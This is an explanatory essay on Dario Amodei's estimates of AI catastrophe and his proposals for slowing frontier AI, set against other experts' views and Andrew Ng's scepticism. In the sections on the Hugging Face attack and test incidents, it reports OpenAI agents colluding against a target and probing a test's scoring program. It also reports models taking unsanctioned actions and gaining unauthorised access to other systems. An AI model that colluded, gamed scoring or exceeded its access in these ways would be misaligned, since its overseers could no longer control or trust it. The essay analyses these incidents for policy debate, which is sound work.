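Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that people will respond well, which would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that they will respond badly, which would leave an 80% risk. Her p(doom) is 4% + 16%, or 20%. Another person's is also 20%, but he thinks the risk is the same whatever people do. She should campaign for better safeguards, while he should consider them useless and ask whether to build AI at all. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, may have been making a similar distinction when he said in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

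### Other people's figures

| Speaker | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI | Up to 20% | His p(doom) |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) |
| Evan Hubinger, head of a safety team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
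| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Things going badly wrong; a catastrophic outcome |

These estimates all come from Axios news reports, which do not always give the speaker's exact definition. Hinton's estimate looks slightly lower than Amodei's, but it covers a narrower event. If extinction makes up less than half of what Amodei means by things going badly, Hinton could be the more worried of the two.

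Musk and Amodei have given similar estimates but talk about them very differently, and the estimates alone don't show how much risk either man is willing to accept. In July 2025 Musk said AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. After giving his 2023 estimate, Amodei said it was "incumbent on us" to make sure the bad outcome did not happen.

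LeCun, like Hinton, calls any such estimate a wild guess, but the two disagree about the danger itself. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is less reassuring than he probably intended, because it depends on how likely nuclear war is, and experts disagree about that too.

### The dispute of September 2026

These estimates were known mostly to people who follow AI until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In his post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than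 in private.

Coxon had moved from OpenAI a few months earlier because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). He then concluded that no company could build the technology safely while racing others.

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

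Hubinger's figure is clearer than any of Amodei's because it is tied to both a specific event and a deadline. It is also more alarming than it looks next to Amodei's 25%, because if he shared it, extinction would account for at least 40% of the bad outcomes in his estimate. Coxon's sentence had an earlier deadline, the end of the decade, and used "could" instead of a probability. The two statements soon became mixed up, and the presenter on PBS News Hour attributed a chance of "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon.

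Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and many people saw it as either a terrible public relations mistake or a deliberate attempt to advertise the company's models through fear. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has long accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to attract investors and shape regulation. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, pointed out on PBS that Coxon had left the company and so had little to gain. Hubinger still worked there, so that defence does not apply to him, but telling the public that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to help sell shares.

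Axios offered a milder explanation, that people in AI laboratories can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before. Some researchers may use the number this way, but it still isn't comforting, since being that unsure whether a product will kill everyone is a good reason not to hurry.

Four days after the resignation, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and what percentage he would put on it. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said that Coxon had been criticising the speed of the whole industry and had called Anthropic the most responsible company in it. Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon, understood him similarly. Coxon's post nevertheless named Anthropic as one of two companies that were not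 acting responsibly, which is compatible with its being the most responsible company in the industry. Amodei then spoke about the chance of "something going wrong" and did not answer Cooper's question about extinction.

### "Grim cosmic dice"

Amodei told Cooper why he no longer likes to give a number. He said he used to talk about "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express himself, but a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said instead that the chance of something going wrong is very low if the world takes the right paths, and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones. He thinks going too slowly can also be a wrong path, because the wrong people might then end up in charge of the technology.

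In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says that people's actions can change the size of the risk. For that reason, he says, he had already rejected some people's picture of building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster" before he founded Anthropic.

If so, he held this view while he was giving interviewers figures of 10% to 25%. The two are consistent, because a total risk can be an average over good and bad responses, as it was for the person who gave an 80% chance to a good one. Giving such a figure doesn't imply that the risk is the same whatever people do.

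His figures do have an uncomfortable implication, though. Suppose "very low" means a 2% risk on the right path, which is again an invented number. If the wrong path always ended in disaster, a total risk of 25% would require a 23% chance of taking it:

chance of the wrong path = (25 − 2) ÷ (100 − 2) = 23%

If the wrong path ended in disaster only half the time, the chance of taking it would have to be about 48%. So if his 25% and his description of the fork are both accurate, he thought in 2025 that companies and governments were quite likely to choose badly, which the description alone doesn't convey.

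He also sounded less sure in June 2026 that people's choices could change the risk. He told Chang that the probability came from how simple the recipe for AI is and how many countries and companies could follow it. No single company or government can change those facts. The risk isn't fixed, but they make it harder to reduce than the November essay suggests.

A lawmaker choosing between policies needs to know how much each one would change the risk, which the total risk doesn't show. The total is more useful to someone who can't influence the outcome and is deciding how worried to be.

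Describing the risk as dependent on the path taken need not make it sound smaller. Paul Christiano, Amodei's co-author on the 2016 paper about accidents, joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better methods of alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Amodei's version is vaguer and commits him to less than his earlier figure of 25%, because "very low" and "even higher" could mean almost anything. A critic could see it as an example of the careful public phrasing Coxon complained about. But in the same interview Amodei said the industry was moving too fast, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to play down the danger.

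### Building at odds of one in four

Many people who hear these numbers ask how anyone can justify building the technology. Axios compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. TechRadar imagined a car with a one in four chance of exploding whenever the driver turned the key. It suggested that most people would walk, while Amodei would become a mechanic and inspect the car before getting in.

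The objection can be set out like this:

1. By Amodei's own estimate, there is up to a one in four chance that AI goes very badly.
2. Anthropic is helping to create that risk.
3. Most of the people who would suffer have not agreed to it.
4. It is wrong to expose people to such a large danger without their agreement.
5. So Anthropic should stop.

Amodei accepts some of this. When Chang raised the 25%, they agreed that nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing, and he said Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower". He also seems uneasy about the lack of consent. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says it has always been "very strange" for a private company to build this technology and that he is uncomfortable with it. He would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but would not want one government to have sole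 control.

His main disagreement is with the second premise. In line with his case for founding the company, he told Chang that Anthropic lowers the total risk by more than it raises it. On this view, Anthropic should be judged by the difference it makes:

Anthropic's effect = risk with Anthropic − risk without Anthropic

If the risk is 25% with Anthropic, the company has made the world safer if the risk would be 30% without it, but has done harm if the risk would be 22%. Neither critics nor Amodei can therefore use the 25% figure alone to show whether Anthropic should exist. Amodei has offered no estimate of the risk in a world without his company.

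He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but cannot promise that its planes will never crash. The comparison leaves out his critics' main concern, which is that nobody can opt out of a world with powerful AI, whereas passengers can choose not to fly. People can also compare airlines' safety using their accident records. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and by the time one did, it would be too late to choose a safer company.

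Amodei's other reply is that refusing to build AI would also harm people. He told CBS that giving up the medical cures forever "doesn't sit right with me", and that authoritarian countries would develop AI anyway. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked him whether the biggest risk was really that people would get too little AI. Amodei said he understood the harm of slow progress from his own family's losses, but he gave more weight to dangers that could "threaten humanity or civilization".

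A rough calculation supports that ranking. About 60 million people die each year, while 1% of the world's population is about 80 million. Even if AI could prevent every death, delaying AI by a year would cause fewer deaths, on average, than adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. A permanent ban is harder to judge this way because people would never get the cures.

Amodei has promised to stop if he ever ceases to believe that safe AI is possible, but the promise is not tied to any percentage. It would not necessarily apply even if the odds of catastrophe became much worse than one in four, because a person can believe that safe AI is possible and still think disaster is the more likely result.

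## From opposing a pause to asking for a slower pace

Amodei has asked governments for stricter rules as AI has become more capable, though he still opposes pausing its development. By 30 November 2026 he wanted a law that would let officials stop a company from training a model they considered too dangerous.

| Date | What he wanted | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Safety tests, but no pause | Models were too weak to learn much from |
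| 2024 | Changes to California's SB 1047 | Early rules might miss the real risks |
| 2025 | Disclosure laws and chip export controls | Lawmakers needed evidence, and democracies needed to stay ahead |
| June 2026 | Mandatory tests and power to block releases | Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were real |
| September 2026 | A slower pace | AI was speeding up AI research, and agents had attacked Hugging Face |
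| 30 November 2026 | A law based on five principles | Companies cannot be left to regulate themselves |

### Why he rejected a pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

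He gave this explanation three years later. His own 2017 experiments on training from human preferences are some evidence against it, since they used much weaker systems and still proved useful. Researchers can probably learn far more about deception from today's models, but a pause in 2023 could still have helped. Legislators could have used the time too. Amodei complained in June 2026 that policy was at least a year behind the technology.

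Amodei supported regulation in July 2023, when he asked in Senate testimony for new models to pass safety tests before release and compared them to cars and aeroplanes. He made much the same proposal in June 2026, after a period of asking for less.

### SB 1047 and the disclosure laws

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It objected mainly to the state enforcing safety rules before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers changed the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

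In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have created paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When it fixes a list of requirements in advance, minor ones can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A legislature may need years to revise such a law, while a company can revise its policy in weeks.

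This is a good argument against writing technical details into a law. It is weaker against a law that sets general duties and lets an agency fill in the details, which is what Amodei now proposes.

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. California passed one called SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Anthropic backed a similar law in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei hoped that disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write more precise rules later. He also opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which offered no federal rules to replace state ones.

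Disclosure has an obvious weakness, which Amodei admits in the September essay. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his remark that, however long Anthropic's reports on its models are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Chips and China

Export controls stop American companies, and some of their foreign partners, from selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei supports the controls because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. In June he wrote that if a country with powerful AI faced one that was three years behind, it could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a group that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries that meet its standards.

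The controls matter more to his argument now that he wants American companies to slow down. In November he estimated that those companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slower pace shrinks this lead, which he hopes tighter controls will preserve. According to NDTV Profit, he also wants action against chip smuggling, theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's.

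Amodei credits the controls with much of America's lead, but the lead may be smaller than he thinks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one capability index. A single index is weak evidence, because two models with similar scores can differ a lot on long or dangerous tasks. If the gap is that small, though, a law that binds only American companies would be much riskier by Amodei's own reasoning.

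### Testing on the model of aviation

By June 2026 Amodei thought the argument for waiting had expired. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and he expected biological dangers to follow. He proposed treating the most capable models like aircraft, which American regulators can keep on the ground until they meet safety standards:

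1. A qualified outside body tests every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government may block or reverse a release if the tests show an unacceptable risk.
4. Developers protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

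The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, because an official with power over releases could punish a company for its politics. He warned that models might later become more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter rules. He said lawmakers should not act too soon, but three months later he asked for stricter rules.

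### AI that speeds up AI research

One of his two reasons in September was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. In his November essay, Amodei writes that current AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. He calls doing so "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

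METR tested the claim that progress inside Anthropic had sped up between August and October 2026. An Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up.

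If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without this extra help, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.23 times, which would be a useful but hardly drastic improvement in productivity.

METR's finding supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, but not his claim that this began in the summer. According to Freedom Bunker, METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so the acceleration could have started in the winter. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR had great difficulty interpreting what it learned from staff.

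The more serious question is whether the acceleration sustains itself. Each generation of AI would have to speed up research enough for the next to arrive sooner still, even as the remaining problems become harder. Suppose one company's pace over four years is 1, 2, 2, 2, and another's is 1, 2, 4, 8. Both double their pace after the first year, but only the second keeps accelerating. METR has measured something like the first doubling, which would look the same at both companies. It also attributed most of the gain to AI assisting researchers, not to AI working alone. So METR's results do not show self-sustaining acceleration, but they do not rule it out in the future.

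The companies themselves have made stronger claims. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. These statements support Amodei's view that the change is happening across the industry, but they can also help the companies attract investors and staff.

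### The attack on Hugging Face

His other reason was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei describes the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that in six to 12 months (by September 2027 at the latest), a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

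METR investigated the incident independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This confirms that the agents cooperated in something nobody had asked for, and it fits Amodei's account of their interest in the scoring program. But his description does not fit the roughly 500 agents that did not take part. METR's findings also don't cover his forecast about the internet, which is a worry about future models.

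Amodei says that milder incidents than OpenAI's have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is his reply to the objection that OpenAI simply ran a dangerous test without proper containment, and that better containment would fix the problem without slowing anything down. Other evidence supports him. Freedom Bunker reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in tests in late July, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

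These incidents are strong evidence that models can act against instructions and that companies have contained them badly. They are weaker evidence for slowing the development of new abilities, because a company could fix its containment and continue at full speed. To argue from them for a slower pace, Amodei also needs the premise that abilities are growing faster than companies can repair such faults. METR's finding about the speed of progress gives that premise some support, but nobody has measured how quickly companies make the repairs.

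### The September plan

Amodei's proposal in September was to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies use the time well. NDTV Profit lists four uses he has in mind: fixing weaknesses in monitoring and containment, improving alignment, developing interpretability, and building tests that capable models cannot evade. His plan has three steps:

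1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can inspect its offices, systems and internal risk assessments and publish most of what they find.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, with ways of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may break laws against cartels, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down together. Amodei therefore asked governments for a limited exemption for cooperation on safety.

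For the third step, he described four levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require safety assessments before release, limit AI's ability to improve itself, and restrict the general pace of development. He thinks the first two are more achievable than the others, because a country that secretly broke a limit on development could gain a decisive advantage.

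Ball calls the essay "a real reversal". It reverses Amodei's view that extra time would be little use, but not his opposition to a pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, said companies could police themselves without a cartel. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

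### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It also reports serious incidents.
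2. Testing and auditing: a government agency or licensed outside body tests models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to admit them, much as some banks have government supervisors working on site.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
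5. Pacing: regulators block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The biggest change since June is that regulators could act before a model is released. Amodei's reason is that a model can do harm inside the company that built it, by escaping its controls or helping to build a more dangerous successor. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a check at release would have come too late.

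He also considered limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he is open to this but prefers the fifth principle, because it rewards companies for making models safer. A company blocked by a regulator can proceed by improving its safeguards, but safety work would not help a company that has used up its computing allowance.

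Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that comply would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### How a waiting period slows the loop

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before it helped to build another. Work on the next model would not stop during the wait, because researchers could continue with the older one. The delay therefore depends on how much faster the new model would have made them:

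delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed with the new model, relative to the old one)

Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. A 90-day wait then delays its successor by 45 days, because the team does half as much work in that time as it would have with the new model. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the delay is 81 days. As a speed limit should, the rule causes little delay when AI adds little to research, and the delay grows as AI speeds up its own development.

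The effect would be greatest under full self-improvement, where each model is needed to build the next. A 90-day wait would then allow at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. Without a wait, the number would depend only on how quickly each model could build the next.

The exemption for safety work may be the weakest part of the rule. Safety research can also make models more useful, as training from human preferences did, so a company could honestly describe much of its capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches says Amodei suggests letting an evaluator judge which research counts as safety work. That could help, but the evaluator would have to understand the research well enough to predict its other possible uses.

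### The missing thresholds

The proposal does not specify how capable a model must be before a regulator can block it, or how much safety must improve in return. It also does not define "significantly more capable", the condition that triggers the waiting period. Diario TI notes that Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

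This is consistent with his complaint that fixed lists of requirements quickly become outdated. But the strictness of the law depends almost entirely on those missing numbers. The agency could set the thresholds so high that no company would ever have to slow down, or so low that the law would amount to the pause Amodei opposes. People who agree with all five principles could therefore want very different laws.

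He welcomes one possible measure, OpenAI's proposal to track capability through perplexity. In its usual sense, perplexity turns a model's average prediction error into a number that is easier to picture:

perplexity = e^(average error)

An error of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is precise and improves smoothly as models grow, but new abilities can appear suddenly. A legal threshold based on perplexity alone could miss a model that had just learned to break into computers.

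### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic has begun to test a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. If the model doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay the next model by only a week. He calls the rule an experiment and says the period may become longer.

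Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. He says no safety incident caused the delay. Smaller research projects will continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

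Some reports mistook a delay in pretraining for a delay in release. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* says that Anthropic put off the release of its next model until January 2027, and CyberScoop also describes the six weeks as a delayed release. Amodei's announcement, reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, says "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". A model that only starts pretraining in January still needs further training and testing, so customers would probably not get it for months.

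The confusion is understandable because Anthropic has also delayed some releases. In a passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei writes that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Neither step has the six-week timetable.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior technical leaders. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If he is right, competitors that have not looked as hard may have thousands of unfixed weaknesses.

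Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that in October Amodei also claimed a larger sacrifice, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months.

Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows when pretraining was supposed to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough for pretraining to begin. The objection also applies to the 14-day rule, since Amodei does not say that anyone will check it. But Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something.

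### Demands for a ban or a stricter law

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If a system would be uncontrollable, waiting 90 days before using it to build something even more capable would help little. Amodei's fifth principle could have the same effect as a ban if regulators refused to approve any model that failed a strict test of control. But his plan would leave that decision to an agency, model by model, rather than have Congress make it once, as Casar wants.

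Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. On thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that the first reason seems to assume a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would still refuse, Mowshowitz argues, he should defend his position with the other two reasons alone.

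A worldwide pause that governments could verify would remove the danger of falling behind China. Amodei's case against pausing would then depend mostly on his confidence that safe AI is possible. He reasonably doubts that anyone could enforce such a pause, but a pause could be desirable even if it were impractical.

Mowshowitz supports much of the November proposal, including the plan to keep liability and let states go further, but he suspects companies could evade anything it made them do. The major developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He says Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Embedded evaluators may partly solve this, since they could compare a report with what happens inside the company, but they would need more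 access than companies have given them so far.

### Fears about regulators and large companies

Other critics think the proposal goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape the rules and keep competitors out, since they can afford large legal teams.

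Amodei anticipated part of the complaint about officials. In June he wanted to limit the power to block models to four specific risks and protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Mynavi News reports that in November he again asked for clear procedures. But his list of risks now includes national security, a broad category that a government could stretch to cover a model it disliked for other reasons. Precise limits in the law and a right of appeal would matter more than the quality of the agency's first leaders.

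Amodei answers the objection about competition by saying that the rules would not apply to smaller companies. That exemption would protect a start-up that builds products with existing models, but not one that tries to catch up with Anthropic. Once it neared the frontier, such a company would have to pay for testing, evaluators and a waiting period with far less money than a company that has just raised $81 billion. In one respect, the waiting period would hurt the leader more, because a competitor using an older model could catch up in the meantime.

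### A newly listed company's interest

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei published the November essay. Critics who think he sells fear or wants to hold back his competitors could point to that rise, but Tech Trenches notes that funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors had known about a delay since October, so the delay is a less likely cause. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, so some investors may have been reacting to a commercial claim.

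The listing also gives Anthropic reasons to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pressure to satisfy Wall Street after the company's value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion. Ten days before the listing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latter only to vetted organisations. Its delays have affected future models more than those it was already selling.

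A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is more awkward for Amodei than the share price. Politico reported on it in October, and Tech Trenches describes the full text, which leaked a few days later. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Amodei wrote six weeks later that states should be free to go further.

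Anthropic said within days that it would change the part about state laws, so the November essay may reflect a real change of position. Or Anthropic may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass, while Amodei described what he would prefer. He has not yet named a bill or a sponsor for his speed limit. If Anthropic lobbies for a bill that includes the waiting period and leaves state laws alone, that would be much better evidence of his commitment than a six-week delay that outsiders cannot check.

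## How his view differs from Andrew Ng's

Andrew Ng led the Baidu team where Amodei began his career in AI, and both worked on the Deep Speech 2 paper. Before joining Baidu, Ng taught AI at Stanford, helped start Google Brain and co-founded Coursera, which offers online courses. He later founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems, and he writes a regular letter in its newsletter, The Batch. He agrees with Amodei that large networks and datasets drive progress, but he regards warnings that AI could cause human extinction as science fiction and thinks companies profit from spreading them.

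### The rocket and its limits

In September 2015, three months before the team published its speech results, Ng told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that AI is like a rocket, with big computers as the engine and data as the fuel. With plenty of fuel but a small engine, the rocket can't leave the ground, and with a huge engine but little fuel, it can't reach orbit. Ng said this was an unpopular opinion among academics. Amodei makes the same point when he compares scaling to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out.

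Ng thought the talk of killer robots and superintelligence was overblown, partly because of how these networks learned. Almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a network is trained on many pairs of inputs and outputs until it can predict the output for a new input. In speech recognition, the input is a recording and the output is its transcript. Ng said that algorithms that could discover things in data without such pairs were "very much in [their] infancy".

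Earlier that year, Ng had also pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more matched English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Amodei was already wondering how much existing networks would improve with more layers and data.

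### Ng's statements from 2015 to 2026

The remark about translation comes from *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview that Robohub (2015) listed on 27 February 2015. Ng said there that he saw no path from the software of the day to software that would "turn evil". He did not work on preventing it for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars and suffer terribly from crowding and pollution hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about that yet. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a written answer from his time at Baidu, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Amodei and his co-authors published "Concrete Problems in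 AI Safety" about three months later.

In 2023 Ng spoke of decades instead of centuries, but he was now talking about human-level AI rather than evil AI. His letter *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* opposed the proposed six-month pause. He thought only governments could make a pause work, and that their intervention would hurt competition and innovation. He also doubted that six months would matter much in a "decades-long journey toward AGI". He accepted that AI had problems, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but said fears about speculative risks distracted people from them.

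That December, Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. He also told the forum that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers.

By November 2025, Ng was worried about how exaggerated claims about AI affect students. In *Safer and Sexier Chatbots, Better Images Through Reasoning*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that some young people would avoid AI because they believed AGI would leave them no meaningful role.

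On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Ng told Bloomberg TV that he was "quite dismayed" by a new "wave of PR", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. In the remarks that NDTV reports, he criticised that month's extinction warnings but did not discuss Amodei's three steps. Ng's most recent remarks on the subject appear to be from 22 October 2026, in New Delhi, more than five weeks before Amodei published his principles for a law.

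### How far scale leads, and how soon

Ng's best argument against short timelines is still about how people learn. In The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of an interview from August, he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He says people can learn to drive in an unfamiliar place with a few minutes of practice, while AI cannot. A system that needs trillions of words to become skilled may lack something that more words will not provide. In March, QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reported that he still expected AGI to take decades.

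Amodei has called the same gap a puzzle, but he doubts that it matters, because a model with very broad knowledge has less need to learn quickly. Progress since 2015 supports his view of how far scale can lead. Training a model to predict the next word turns ordinary text into pairs of inputs and outputs, so nobody has to label it. This is close to the narrow form of learning that Ng described. With enough text and computing power, this training produced models that can translate and write programs.

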